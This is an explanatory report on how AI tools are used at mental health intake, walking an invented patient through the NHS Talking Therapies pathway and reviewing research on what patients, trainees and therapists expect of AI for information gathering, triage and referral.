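# What patients and trainees expect of AI at mental health intake: information gathering, triage and referral

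## How people enter mental health care and where AI is used

Intake in mental health care covers everything between a person's first request for help and the start of treatment. Someone has to find out what is wrong, judge how urgent it is, choose a level of care (such as a self-help course, weekly therapy or a hospital admission) and find a clinician who can provide it. Receptionists, family doctors and therapists have traditionally done this with forms and phone calls. Clinics now use software for part of this work, and some of it runs on a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can hold an open-ended conversation and summarize it.

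Patients expect AI at intake to gather details a therapist might overlook, assess a person's overall condition, and refer them to a suitable therapist. So do trainees, the students of psychology, counselling and psychiatry who will one day work with it. How reasonable these expectations are depends a good deal on how intake works without AI, which few outsiders see.

England's NHS Talking Therapies, a free national service for adults with depression and anxiety disorders, publishes both its rules and its numbers. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2024-25* reports 1.81 million referrals, 1.21 million referrals that led to use of the service, and 670,419 completed courses of treatment. These figures do not follow the same people through the year, and some of those who did not complete treatment needed only advice or a different service. Still,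 there were more than two and a half referrals for every completed course, so many people go through some part of intake and never finish a treatment.

### One person, five steps

NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018), now in its March 2024 edition, divides the route into care into five steps: presentation, referral, the start of the pathway, assessment, and next steps. Dawn, an invented patient who will illustrate these steps, is 34 and works in the accounts office of a builders' merchant in Plymouth. Over two years she has stopped going to meetings, turned down a promotion and started eating lunch in her car. She feels low, sleeps badly and thinks she is depressed. She is, but she also has an underlying social anxiety disorder, an intense fear of other people's scrutiny, which nobody has recognised yet.

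Presentation is the moment she tells someone. She mentions her sleep to her GP (family doctor), who suggests she contact the service herself.

The next step is referral. Dawn doesn't need a diagnosis or a doctor's letter, since the NHS (2025) lets anyone in England aged 18 or over refer themselves, and 16- and 17-year-olds in some areas. On the website of Livewell Southwest, which takes referrals for Plymouth, she must first say whether she currently poses a risk to herself or anyone else. She could also have telephoned, or her GP could have written. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, examined this stage when it assessed intake software. In NICE's *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025), outside reviewers report that the amount and type of information a service receives vary with the referral route.

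The pathway starts when the service receives a referral. The service always checks for risk first, then for eligibility (the patient's age and whether their GP is in the area) and suitability (whether it treats the patient's problem). Who does this depends on the local service. The eight experts consulted by the reviewers described three arrangements: a health professional reads every referral, an administrator reads them and passes on anything alarming, or nobody checks in advance and all three checks happen at the first appointment. People who fail the check get a letter explaining why.

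Dawn passes and goes on to an assessment with a clinician, often by telephone, which usually takes 45 to 60 minutes. The clinician reviews the referral, collects any missing questionnaires, discusses her circumstances and what she wants from therapy, and agrees a safety plan with her. Most importantly, the clinician chooses a "problem descriptor", the diagnostic code for her main problem. NHS England tells clinicians to screen for every condition the service treats before choosing one, because practitioners are fairly good at noticing depression but often miss anxiety disorders. It cites a 2014 national survey in which fewer than a quarter of people with an anxiety disorder had ever had a professional recognise it.

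The next steps depend on the code. Choosing them is triage in the full sense, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care and at what level, though NHS staff also use the word for the quick sift at the start of the pathway. Most people begin with the least intrusive treatment likely to work, such as guided self-help with a psychological wellbeing practitioner, and move up to a more highly trained therapist if it fails. But NHS England wants people with social anxiety to go straight to individual cognitive behavioural therapy with a specialist. So if the clinician writes down "depression", Dawn may well get a workbook and some short calls about her mood. If the clinician writes down "social anxiety disorder", she joins the queue for a therapist with the right training, and should have some say in who it is, for instance whether it is a man or a woman.

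### Where it goes wrong

Problems often start at referral. Clinical experts cited in NICE's *Committee discussion* said that less experienced staff often collect too little routine information, which leads to wrong diagnoses. Clinicians then spend part of the assessment asking for information they should already have, and in some services staff copy and paste answers from one system into another. Clinicians should also repeat the standard questionnaires if more than two weeks have passed since the person filled them in. In *Mental Health Services* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Zubir Ahmed put the mean wait for a first appointment in 2024/25 at 21.5 days, so many people who complete the questionnaires when they refer themselves will have to do so again.

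A three-week wait is well within the official targets, which are for 75% of people to have a first session within six weeks and 95% within 18 weeks. In NHS England's annual figures for 2024-25, 91.6% had one within six weeks. But the standard makes the service look better than it is, for two reasons. It counts only people who finished a course of treatment, so it leaves out anyone who gave up waiting. It also measures the wait only up to the first session, which is mostly assessment. Therapy proper begins at the second session, and NHS England itself warns services against giving people an early first appointment and then putting them on an internal waiting list. Ahmed also reported that, at the end of 2025, 118,988 open referrals had not yet led to a first appointment.

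Some patients are referred on to another service. Talking Therapies takes on problems that one clinician working alone can treat, and it is not set up for psychosis, bipolar disorder, eating disorders or someone with a clear intention to end their life. It is not always clear which patients fit. According to Wandsworth Talking Therapies' *Information for GPs and professionals*, a senior clinician at that London service reads complex referrals first, and even after an assessment the service may send the patient to another team. Rethink Mental Illness' *Right treatment right time* (2025) quotes a respondent who described a cycle of hospital stays for self-harm and referrals that nobody acted on before the next crisis. This is a single account from someone much more ill than Dawn, so it does not show how common the problem is. NICE's committee noted a lack of evidence on what happens to people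 whom the service cannot take or sends elsewhere.

### The two questionnaires

Almost every intake tool, with or without AI, includes two short self-report forms, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. On both, the person rates how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and the score is the sum of the ratings. The nine PHQ-9 items cover loss of interest, low mood, poor sleep or sleeping too much, tiredness, poor appetite or overeating, feeling like a failure, trouble concentrating, being noticeably slowed down or restless, and thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. The seven GAD-7 items cover nervousness, uncontrollable worry, worry about many different things, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability and a sense that something awful might happen.

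| Severity band | PHQ-9 (0 to 27) | GAD-7 (0 to 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Mild | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 10–14 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | no such band |
| Severe | 20–27 | 15–21 |

Talking Therapies counts a patient as a clinical case if they score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 or 8 or more on the GAD-7. Patients whose main problem was depression averaged 17.2 on the PHQ-9 in 2022/23, so the service does not see only mild cases.

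Suppose Dawn mainly needs help with social anxiety but scores 13 for depression and 6 for anxiety, which indicates moderate depression and no anxiety worth treating. NHS England notes that people with social anxiety can score below the GAD-7 threshold because they avoid the situations they fear, even when the condition severely disrupts their lives. A separate questionnaire, the Social Phobia Inventory, would probably identify Dawn's social anxiety, but only if someone thinks to give it to her. Most people who come to the service have high scores, but this does not establish that they have clinical depression or generalised anxiety disorder. The scores measure how severe certain symptoms are, and a clinician still has to work out what is causing them.

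### Two ways to be wrong

Any test that sorts people into cases and non-cases will miss some true cases and flag some non-cases. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged.

An invented example shows why a buyer needs to know both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose 1,000 people fill in an online form, 50 of them need a call today, and the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 45 of the 50 and misses 5. It also flags 95 of the 950 who can wait. Staff have 140 urgent calls to make, about two-thirds of them to people who could have waited. When urgent cases are rare, even a good test produces mostly false alarms. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce the false alarms, but the software would probably miss more than 5 of the people who needed the call.

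These mistakes are called under-triage, which means rating a person as less urgent or in need of less care than they are, and over-triage, which means the reverse. Under-triage can leave someone in danger, while over-triage mostly wastes clinicians' time that other people in the queue could have used. If Dawn ends up with a workbook for depression, that is also under-triage, but an alarm for suicide risk would not detect it.

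### Four things that patients may all call "AI"

A questionnaire algorithm adds up the answers to fixed questions and applies fixed rules to reach a recommendation, without using a language model. The online "e-visit" at Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer and hospital group, works this way. The same answers always give the same result, so anyone with access to the rules can check them. However, the algorithm cannot pick up anything its questions don't cover. More elaborate versions adapt the questions as the person answers. Censeo Digital, one of the products NICE's reviewers looked at, selects each person's questions from a bank of more than 1,200.

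A chatbot with a machine-learning component feels more like a conversation, though its makers wrote the script. The machine-learning component has a narrower task in the background, such as predicting from past cases which problem a person probably has. About 40% of Talking Therapies services were using Limbic Access, the best-known example, when NICE assessed it, according to NICE's *Information about the technologies*. If a tool like this predicted social anxiety, it could give Dawn the questionnaire that nobody else thought of.

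A language model that conducts the interview, as in PhippsBot, can generate its own follow-up questions. If Dawn types that she eats lunch in the car, it can generate a question about why, which a fixed form would not do. But two people with the same problem may have quite different interviews, and the clinician receives a newly written summary, which leaves room for omissions and mistakes that a table of scores does not.

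The last type reads existing health records to help staff sort referrals, and need not talk to the patient. CHRONOSIG, a British research project, is based on this idea. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Mental Health*, also list medical records among the data that developers feed to conversational systems for assessment and triage. A system that relies on records can use only what someone has written down. A patient with twenty years of notes may have more on file than a tired clinician has read, while Dawn's record has only a line about poor sleep.

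Evidence that a scripted chatbot works at intake shows very little about whether a language model that generates its own replies would work there. Chen and colleagues reviewed 92 studies of language models in mental health and found that few had tested them in real healthcare settings.

### Collecting, advising and deciding

A clinic can allow the same kind of software to collect information, give an opinion or make a decision, and permission for one does not imply permission for the others. In Dawn's case, collecting information means passing on her answers and scores. The software would be giving an opinion if it wrote "probable depression" in the report, and making a decision if it enrolled her in a self-help course or turned her away before any clinician had read her answers.

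An error does more harm as the tool moves from recording answers to giving opinions to making decisions. If the tool records an answer wrongly, the clinician can correct it by asking again. A wrong opinion is harder to set aside because the clinician starts the call with it in mind. A wrong decision may never be discovered, because the person who could have noticed it never meets the patient.

For Talking Therapies, NHS England allows software to gather information in advance, but a clinician must complete a full assessment before anyone assigns a problem descriptor or starts a course of treatment. NICE similarly left diagnosis out of its assessment of the tools. Its committee called them low risk partly because they make no clinical judgement independently of the professional, so that verdict does not apply to a tool with more authority.

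Tools that offer an opinion fall between those that only collect information and those that make decisions. Limbic Access, for example, can suggest possible problem descriptors, a function that NICE left outside the scope of its assessment, and it is in a higher medical device class than its competitor Wysa. Even a tool that only collects information has to choose what to put at the top of its summary, and experts told NICE's committee that algorithms that present information selectively could push clinicians towards a wrong diagnosis. Automatically redirecting people because their GP is in the wrong area is also, strictly speaking, a decision, though one that is easy to check and appeal. Services do not always follow the written limits. While scoping its assessment, NICE learned that some areas were already using digital tools to send people straight into online therapy without a clinician's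 assessment, against NHS England's rules.

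## What patients, trainees and therapists say they expect

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *When and How to Integrate Multimodal Large Language Models in College Psychotherapy*, asked therapists and students at Chinese universities what a multimodal language model, one that takes in voice or images as well as text, should be able to do in campus counselling. Between them, four students named all three expectations of AI at intake: information gathering, triage and referral. Researchers in Britain, Canada, Sweden and the United States have heard similar hopes from patients, though they asked different questions, often about software that did not exist yet.

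### The Chinese campus study

Wang and colleagues held online focus groups with 15 campus therapists in April and May 2024 and interviewed 20 students for half an hour each that June. Five of the students had never had therapy. The other 15 had mental health problems of varying severity, which the researchers classed as distress, disorder or illness. All 35 participants had used language models before, and all watched a short video about what the technology might do in therapy, such as recognising emotions. Therapists invited their own clients to be the students with mental health problems, which probably favoured people who get on well with both AI and therapy.

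O3, a student in the disorder group, thought that "some details might be overlooked" when humans talk and that a model could be more comprehensive. D3, from the distress group, suggested a model could help the therapist gather information before or during counselling. N4 said therapy would involve "an assessment of the person's overall condition". I4, from the illness group, wanted the model to triage people when they first arrive and "assign you to the most suitable therapist", or to a specialist in their concerns.

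O3 and I4 study applied psychology, and D3 studies mental health education. All three speak as clients, but they may also do this work one day, and they have probably learned in class what an intake interview is for. A student in another field might never have thought of triage. N4, by contrast, studies industrial engineering and is in the group that had never had therapy. Her remark is also the vaguest of the four, since she says little more than that assessment is part of the job.

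Wang and colleagues report that 20 of the 35 interviewees emphasised collecting, organising and analysing client information, and 16 recommended triage or a two-way matching system, which would use past records and therapists' specialties to pair clients with therapists. Their abstract says that users "widely expect" triage matching, which is too strong for 46%. But it is hard to tell how many interviewees agreed, because the interviews were loosely structured and someone who didn't mention matching may still like the idea.

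The counts also combine therapists and students. Wang and colleagues write that fewer than half of the students brought up triage, under which they include information gathering, analysis and referral. If they coded both groups' answers in the same way, at most nine of the 20 people who emphasised information gathering were students, and at least 11 were therapists. Therapists, who would be spared the work, therefore seem to have been keener on the idea than the students, who would have to answer the questions. The students' most common request was unrelated to intake. Half of them wanted a model that follows the session, detects the client's emotions and makes suggestions to the therapist.

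The third part of the study was an online survey of 366 students who had used campus counselling. It is much larger than the interviews, but it did not ask about overlooked details, overall condition or matching. It asked how willing the students were to use a model at five points:

| Use of the model | Mean acceptance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Gathering information before counselling | 4.1 |
| Assisting during sessions | 4.0 |
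| Feedback and evaluation afterwards | 4.2 |
| Everyday support without a therapist | 3.9 |
| Therapy by the model alone | 3.8 |

The highest and lowest means are 0.4 points apart, which is less than any of their standard deviations (0.5 or 0.6). These means suggest that the students would accept AI for therapy almost as readily as for intake, but in the interviews only half of the 20 students were positive about an AI therapist, and a good number flatly opposed it. The table mostly shows that students who fill in a survey about AI in counselling tend to choose "agree". It doesn't rank the uses, because Wang and colleagues tested what predicts acceptance at each point, not whether students accept one use more than another.

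Students were more willing to let an AI model gather information before counselling if they trusted it, used such models often, or saw it as a mentor rather than a servant. This is a slight concern for clinics, because the people most willing to answer the software's questions may also be the least likely to object when it gets something wrong.

The interviews are also dated. Wang and colleagues name GPT-5 as their reference model, but they finished interviewing more than a year before OpenAI released it. The students and therapists had much weaker models in mind, along with whatever the video led them to imagine.

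### Predicting, wanting and accepting

In papers, "expectations" can mean what people predict AI will do, what they want from it, or what they would tolerate. A person may predict a use of AI and dread it, want it but doubt it will ever work, or put up with it to avoid a long wait. These differences matter to anyone deciding what to buy. Wang and colleagues asked the students about their wishes when they asked what functions an AI assistant needed to have. They also asked whether the students were comfortable with a counsellor using a model to collect and analyse their information in advance, which is a question about permission and covers only tools used by a counsellor.

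Petersson, Ahlborg and Häggström Westberg (2025), in *I Believe That AI Will Recognize the Problem Before It Happens*, interviewed 25 people in their twenties (one was 30) who had sought help at a university's student health centre in Sweden. They were confident that AI would improve triage, screening and diagnosis. They thought it would show them where to get help, put the right people at the front of the queue, and pass information between clinicians so that they would not have to repeat their story. They rarely explained how AI would get the information. Many had never seen the kind of AI they were describing, because most of the interviews took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

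One interviewee feared that a forecast could fulfil itself, because if the AI had said they would be anxious in five months, nothing they did today would seem to matter. Others feared that AI would frighten people by suggesting more serious disorders than they had, or that it would absorb its programmers' prejudices. These young adults believed that AI would reduce the need for doctors but did not expect it to solve the staff shortage. Those two views seem hard to reconcile, but Petersson and colleagues chose not to challenge what people told them.

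People's wishes are usually more modest, and tend to start from something that has gone wrong. *AI assisted triage of UK patients in mental health care services* (Smith, Hamer-Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute focus group about CHRONOSIG, the British health-records project. CHRONOSIG would suggest triage outcomes for people whose depression has not responded to the usual treatments. The 16 participants had used mental health services or cared for someone who had. They wanted shorter waits, less time stuck between services and quicker recognition that someone needs specialist help.

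They also saw that poor records can weaken any tool that relies on them. Several had notes that were incomplete or kept in different places, and one distrusted AI because of "garbage in, garbage out". Another wanted to know which factors the tool had taken into account, and pointed out that the clinician might not know either. The group agreed unanimously that the tool should be used as part of a consultation with a clinician, never alone.

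The participants were a friendly audience, since they were paid co-researchers, some of them from CHRONOSIG's own advisory group, and people who give their time to a project tend to hope it works. They received a summary of the project beforehand, and the moderators invited them to compare it with QRISK, a calculator that British doctors already use to estimate the risk of a heart attack or stroke. Those who gave their age were between 35 and 71, and nearly all were White British. To limit bias, Smith and colleagues had two researchers from outside the project analyse the discussion, but this could not correct for bias in who took part.

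The patient experts who advised NICE on intake software for NHS Talking Therapies similarly hoped for faster access, better identification of the right treatment and less repetition. They also feared that the software would make implicit judgements about a person's mental health, influence the choice of treatment without a formal clinical assessment, and send people to the wrong service. Their hopes and fears both concern how the software works out what a person needs.

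### What patients would accept

NICE also surveyed people who had used Talking Therapies. Of the 433 respondents, 82% were willing to use digital technologies before their assessment. They liked the convenience and feeling in control of what they disclosed. The question was about "digital technologies", which would include an ordinary online form, so the result doesn't show that patients accept AI. Coincidentally, 82% also said that the service had asked them for details in advance, mostly by phone or online, so for many respondents the proposal was close to what they had already done. Some respondents found it hard to describe their symptoms digitally and preferred to talk to a professional in person.

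Far fewer people have told researchers about AI triage after going through it. Knyahnytskyi, Eadie and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions and insights*, surveyed psychiatric outpatients at a hospital in Kingston, Ontario, who had been on a waiting list. The patients described their problems in their own words and filled in symptom questionnaires. AI software then rated the severity as mild, moderate or severe, recommended how soon they should see a psychiatrist, and suggested online therapy with a higher or lower level of human support. A psychiatrist reviewed every recommendation before it took effect.

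Of the 101 patients, 45 wrote about the experience afterwards. Many liked the speed. One had been unable to get a psychiatrist through the family doctor and called the trial "an enabler", and another had finally received help and medication "after 37 years". One patient would accept AI for intake but not for diagnosis or continuing treatment. Another saw no use in a quicker service that did not address their needs.

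Another patient complained that "the AI diagnosed me with depression when my real problem is ADHD". The AI had not technically diagnosed anyone, and Knyahnytskyi and colleagues treat remarks like this as a misunderstanding that better information for patients would clear up. That explanation seems too simple, because the online courses were for particular disorders, such as depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. A patient who answers a program's questions and is then put on a depression course can reasonably conclude that she has been judged to be depressed. The hospital also showed patients the recommendation without the reasoning behind it, which probably made that conclusion more likely.

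These 45 replies are better evidence than most because the patients were describing their own experience. But they typed their answers into a survey, so nobody could ask what they meant. Knyahnytskyi and colleagues did not record the patients' age or sex, or say how many held each view. The patients had also received the triage and online therapy together, so someone annoyed by the therapy's deadlines may have judged the triage more harshly. Some of the researchers had helped develop the software, though the two main analysts had no direct connection with it.

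Some patients in the United States also distinguish between intake and treatment. Lee, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health*, interviewed 29 patients of a Massachusetts health system who had mild to moderate anxiety. Time ran short, so only 17 of them answered the questions about what they would find acceptable, and 11 of those said that AI therapy with no human involvement was not. Some were more comfortable with AI doing simpler tasks. A 28-year-old woman could not imagine AI replacing a therapist, but thought it could handle initial screenings and "matching the patient to the correct health care provider". She had also complained that to get help from customer service "you have to go through 400 chatbots", so a clinic that greets her with a chatbot will need to make sure that it isn't another obstacle to getting help.

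She described screening and matching as "administrative tasks", and this may explain much of the goodwill towards AI at intake, since people may be more willing to let a machine handle paperwork. But intake also determines what care patients get, such as whether Dawn gets a specialist or a workbook. Patients who accept AI for administration may not realise that they are also accepting it for that decision. It would be interesting to explain this to patients and ask them again, which none of these researchers did.

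Many people also accept AI for mild problems and reject it for serious ones. Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, interviewed 20 people in the UK with mental health conditions who already use language models for support. The interviewees found the models useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts. Almost all of Lee and colleagues' interviewees expected a human to step in if someone mentioned self-harm or harming others.

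This rule is sensible for treatment but hard to apply at intake. Nobody knows how serious a person's problem is until someone has assessed it, so a clinic cannot reserve its intake tool for mild cases without doing the triage first. The interviews are not much help with this, partly because Lee and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of suicide attempts or psychosis, the people for whom a mistake at intake would be most dangerous.

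### Patients who would rather have no AI

Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI* summarises a study by Sidney Shaw and Darin Bell, published in August 2026, that seems to contradict this goodwill. Shaw and Bell surveyed 201 adults about therapy by video or text in which the therapist used AI to help with the dialogue openly, used it secretly, or did not use it. Therapy without AI scored 6.57 for acceptability on a scale from 1 to 7. Open use of AI lowered the score by 2.89 points in text chats and 3.09 in video sessions, to below the middle of the scale. Secret use lowered it by more than 4.6 points in both, close to the bottom. People familiar with therapy chatbots reacted slightly better to open use, but the pattern held across demographic groups and for people with and without experience of therapy.

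These are very large differences, and the study has a proper comparison, which most of the interviews lack. However, it concerns what the therapist says to the patient in therapy, which is probably where people mind AI most. Someone who would be hurt to learn that software wrote her therapist's sympathetic reply may not mind if software asks her how she is sleeping. The respondents also came from the general population, and most were presumably not looking for a therapist.

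A smaller study by Arbanas, Badurina and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Psychiatry*, surveyed 121 psychiatric outpatients in Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, a third of whom had schizophrenia-related disorders. Their average satisfaction rating was 4.67 out of 5 for psychiatrists, 3.94 for pharmacists and 3.66 for ChatGPT. They liked the chatbot's constant availability but missed the human contact. However, these patients already had a psychiatrist, and someone who has spent months on a waiting list might give different ratings.

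Most of the apparent conflict probably arises because people accept AI much more readily when the alternative is a waiting list than when it is a person. Shaw and Bell offered a therapist without AI as one of the options, and people preferred it by a wide margin. The patients in Kingston were on a waiting list, and one of Lee and colleagues' interviewees said that even digital therapy without any human involvement was "better than nothing". A service that quotes patients' acceptance of AI should therefore say what the alternative was. The most useful study would offer people seeking help a choice between an AI interview today and a human one in three weeks, and record which they take.

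### Trainees

Some trainees are unimpressed by how humans handle intake. In *Students’ Perspectives on Digital Psychotherapy*, an interview study of medical and psychology students, 14 of the 20 participants accepted AI support in making a diagnosis. One student's reason was that the two or three sessions meant for diagnosis "are never or almost never actually made", especially in hospitals. O3 made a similar point about overlooked details. Both students were complaining about rushed human assessments at least as much as they were praising AI, so a service could meet part of this expectation without AI by giving its clinicians more time.

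Larger surveys of trainees are less relevant to intake. Kleine, Kokje and colleagues (2023) asked 206 psychology students and trainee psychotherapists whether they intended to use two tools (*Attitudes Toward the Adoption of 2 Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mental Health Tools*). One gives therapists feedback on how well they stick to motivational interviewing, a counselling technique. Trainees who would welcome this feedback might still object to software interviewing their patients.

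Several doctoral students in *Classroom Integration of AI-Simulated Patients and Automated Feedback in Doctoral Psychotherapy Training* were open to AI in their own training and in administration, while some had reservations about its use in clinical care. One student's reason for using AI had little to do with patients: other therapists will use it, and "we will be competing with those who know how to utilize it". Some trainees who say they intend to use AI may be making a prediction about the job market.

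Trainees also make up most of the therapist sample in a German study, *Navigating the complexity of AI adoption in psychotherapy* (Cecil, Schaffernak and colleagues, 2026). It ran separate focus groups between March and May 2024 with 13 patients and 19 therapists, 17 of whom were still in training. The discussions were about AI in treatment, but some of the functions people asked for, such as detecting suicidality and helping to choose between treatments, would be just as relevant at intake. As in the other studies, both patients and therapists thought AI useful for milder conditions and were hesitant about using it for severe ones.

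One of the German therapists feared the opposite of what O3 hoped for. This therapist said that people are too complex for an algorithm that reacts to certain words, and that "the risk that we overlook something or miss something" is very high. Both could be right, because O3 had in mind a model that follows a whole conversation, while the therapist was describing something closer to a keyword filter.

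Therapists in these groups also worried that AI would help patients, particularly those with social anxiety, to avoid other people. Dawn might well find it easier to type to a chatbot than to phone a stranger. One of the young Swedes similarly said that with a human "you're a little afraid of being judged". At intake this is mainly an advantage, because it gets her into the service. It would become a problem if she then went through her whole treatment without having to speak to anyone.

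Both patients and therapists in Germany insisted that AI should supplement therapy and not replace it. This is the most consistent finding in the literature, but the moderators in this study primed participants to agree. They told them at the start of each session that qualified professionals should always oversee AI systems, which "cannot fully replace the human aspect of therapy". The participants may well have thought so anyway, since people in several other countries reached the same view, but this study cannot show that.

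All of these trainees are students of psychology, psychotherapy or medicine. Psychiatry residents, who are qualified doctors training as specialists, see more emergencies and prescribe drugs, so they may want different things from an intake tool.

### Qualified therapists

Among the therapists Wang and colleagues interviewed, intake was the least controversial use of AI. A junior therapist thought AI could collect the client's family background and developmental history. A mid-career therapist wanted to use it to gather basic information and then match the client with a suitable therapist, which would save a good deal of staff time. A senior therapist suggested that students could complete an assessment on their own in the waiting room. Another junior therapist wanted the software to sort clients by condition and include additional questions when an illness might be affecting someone's grasp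 of reality. This last task is difficult because the software would have to detect that the client's answers may be unreliable.

Junior and senior therapists differed more about later stages of the process. The juniors were happy to have a model assist during sessions, for instance by prompting them, but fewer of the mid-career and senior therapists saw a use for it there. Wang and colleagues attribute this caution to greater experience and a stronger sense of risk. But the five juniors were all between 27 and 29 and the five seniors between 37 and 60, so age could explain the difference just as well. One senior therapist was an exception and wanted help with crisis assessment, the most dangerous task on the list, because it would greatly reduce the pressure on staff.

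*Clinicians' Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI*, a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians were most comfortable with AI for notes and reports. They saw promise in screening and triage, but were more wary of diagnosis, crisis response and anything that deals directly with patients. An intake chatbot helps with triage but also talks to patients, some of whom will be in crisis. Clinicians who say they support AI for triage may be imagining a tool like CHRONOSIG rather than a chatbot. In an international survey, *Mental health practitioners' perceptions and adoption intentions of AI-enabled technologies*, respondents were also less hesitant about tools for clinicians than about tools for patients, and more interested in learning about AI than in using it.

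Kuang, Pope and Zhang (2026), in *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*, examined the sources of this caution by interviewing 18 practising therapists in the United States between January and May 2025. Several already used language models to draft notes, translate exercises or write homework for clients. The therapists' trust depended mainly on their control over the tool, and they were comfortable as long as they could write the prompt, check the output and delete the data. One therapist, who happily used ChatGPT for other things, would not ask it what was wrong with a client and said she relied on people for that.

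This kind of trust does not carry over easily to intake. A therapist who writes a prompt and checks the reply controls the process. With an intake tool, someone else has chosen the software and the questions, and the therapist sees only a summary after the conversation is over, so she can't tell what the tool failed to ask. Therapists who like AI as a private assistant could therefore be quite hostile to it at intake, and it would be rash to treat their enthusiasm as support for intake tools.

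They also trusted other people's use of AI less than their own. One therapist who teaches worried that students would never learn to write clinical notes if a program did it for them. The same could happen with intake interviews. Conducting many interviews teaches trainees to notice what a patient leaves out. If software asks most of the questions, trainees will get less practice at this skill, which they need to check the software's work.

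Some patients already use AI on their own before intake. One of the therapists described clients who had gone through their symptoms with ChatGPT before the appointment, which had helped them organise their thoughts. She used this to start the conversation, asking what they had talked about and how the chatbot had reached its conclusions. Another therapist suggested asking every new client at intake how often they use AI and what for. Any clinic could start doing this immediately at no cost, and clinicians would learn whether a client had already talked through their problems with a chatbot.

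## Collecting information before the first session

Human interviewers overlook details, as the student O3 suspected, and several studies have measured how much. These studies usually compare a routine interview, in which the clinician decides what to ask, with a structured one, in which the interviewer asks set questions about each disorder.

Zimmerman and Mattia (1999), in *Psychiatric diagnosis in clinical practice*, compared ordinary and structured interviews at one psychiatric practice. Clinicians interviewed 500 new patients in the ordinary way, and the practice then switched to structured interviews for another 500. Fewer than 10% of patients given ordinary interviews received three or more diagnoses, compared with more than a third of those given structured interviews. The two groups had similar backgrounds and scores on symptom questionnaires, so the second group was probably not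 much more ill. Ordinary interviews missed anxiety disorders especially often.

Clinicians still miss other disorders in patients they treat for depression. *Frequency and correlates of inaccurate psychiatric diagnoses in 401 adults* (Nöhles, Adam and colleagues, 2026) studied people with suicidal thoughts whom German hospitals had admitted for depression. The treating clinicians recorded an anxiety disorder in 7.5% of these patients, while structured interviews identified anxiety disorders in 45.1%. Depression was the wrong main diagnosis for 42 patients, 19 of whom had bipolar disorder, which antidepressants alone can make worse. A Swedish study, *Recognition of personality disorder and anxiety disorder comorbidity*, is closer to Dawn's case. Among 274 patients treated for depression, medical records listed social phobia (an older name for social anxiety disorder) for four, while a structured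 assessment found it in 71.

Some of the extra diagnoses are not real discoveries. *Does method matter*, a study of patients admitted with psychosis for the first time, argues that structured interviews encourage clinicians to count several disorders where there is only one, because anxiety and low mood are often part of schizophrenia. Going through symptoms in a fixed order can also separate them from the patient's life story. Some clinicians may have noticed an anxiety disorder without recording it, but that would not easily explain a difference between four and 71.

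The structured interviews found more because somebody asked more questions, which doesn't require AI. In *The Mini-International Neuropsychiatric Interview is useful and well accepted*, a study of one such interview in primary care, many patients preferred set questions to telling their story in their own words. The questions also helped them mention shameful problems they would otherwise have kept to themselves, though the yes-or-no format could be constraining. An AI interviewer therefore needs to do better than a thorough questionnaire, which is harder to beat than a rushed clinician.

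### What people tell a computer

Patients sometimes withhold information at intake, and a computer may be better than a clinician at drawing it out. The review *Information and communication technology-based interventions for suicide prevention implemented in clinical settings* describes a 1989 study by Levine and colleagues in which patients seemed willing to tell a computer things they might not tell a clinician. The computer interview also appeared to predict suicidality better than the clinician's did. The computer had nothing like a language model, so the effect does not depend on sophisticated conversation.

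Lucas and colleagues later built a human-looking virtual interviewer to ask military personnel about post-traumatic stress. According to *A Mobile Application-Based Relational Agent as a Health Professional for COVID-19 Patients*, 156 people tried it over two stages, and they disclosed more symptoms to it than on the official paper assessment or an anonymous version of that assessment. In *A multimodal dialog approach to mental state characterization*, one user of another on-screen interviewer felt more open "because it wasn't a real person".

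At intake, a person reads the answers. In *A qualitative study examining the benefits and challenges of incorporating patient-reported outcome* questionnaires into HIV care, patients and staff disagreed about whether people would be more honest with a computer. One physician feared that "their answers are going to change" once patients knew the answers were part of the record. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* (2026) adds that people can tell AI about their distress without feeling less ashamed of it. A patient might type that she blushes when colleagues look at her and still be unable to say so to a clinician on the phone three weeks later. The clinician would then have to bring it up, and can only do so if the tool has passed it on.

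Typing may also spare some people a tiring explanation. For *Relational Mediators*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 therapists and 12 clients from marginalised groups in China, including LGBTQ+ people, and found that the burden of educating therapists about clients' identities fell on the clients. An intake tool could let them explain once, in advance, but it would not help the therapist understand the explanation.

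### Three ways to ask

What happens when Dawn reports eating lunch in her car depends on the kind of software.

| | Fixed form | Scripted chatbot | Interview by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can ask | The same questions for everyone, or extra ones at set scores | Questions its makers wrote, in an order that depends on the answers | Anything its instructions allow |
| When it follows up | When a score or a ticked box triggers a rule | When an answer matches a rule or a prediction | After any answer, if the model treats it as important |
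| What happens to the lunches in the car | They go in a comments box, if there is one | They may trigger a social anxiety questionnaire, if the makers planned for it | The model can ask what she is avoiding, or move on to her appetite |
| Usual way to fail | No question covers the problem | No branch covers the problem, or the software misreads free text | The model skips a topic or drops it too early |

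A clinic buying a language model can't read its interviews in advance, as it could read the questions on a form. A sensible compromise is to make certain questions compulsory and let the model follow up on the answers.

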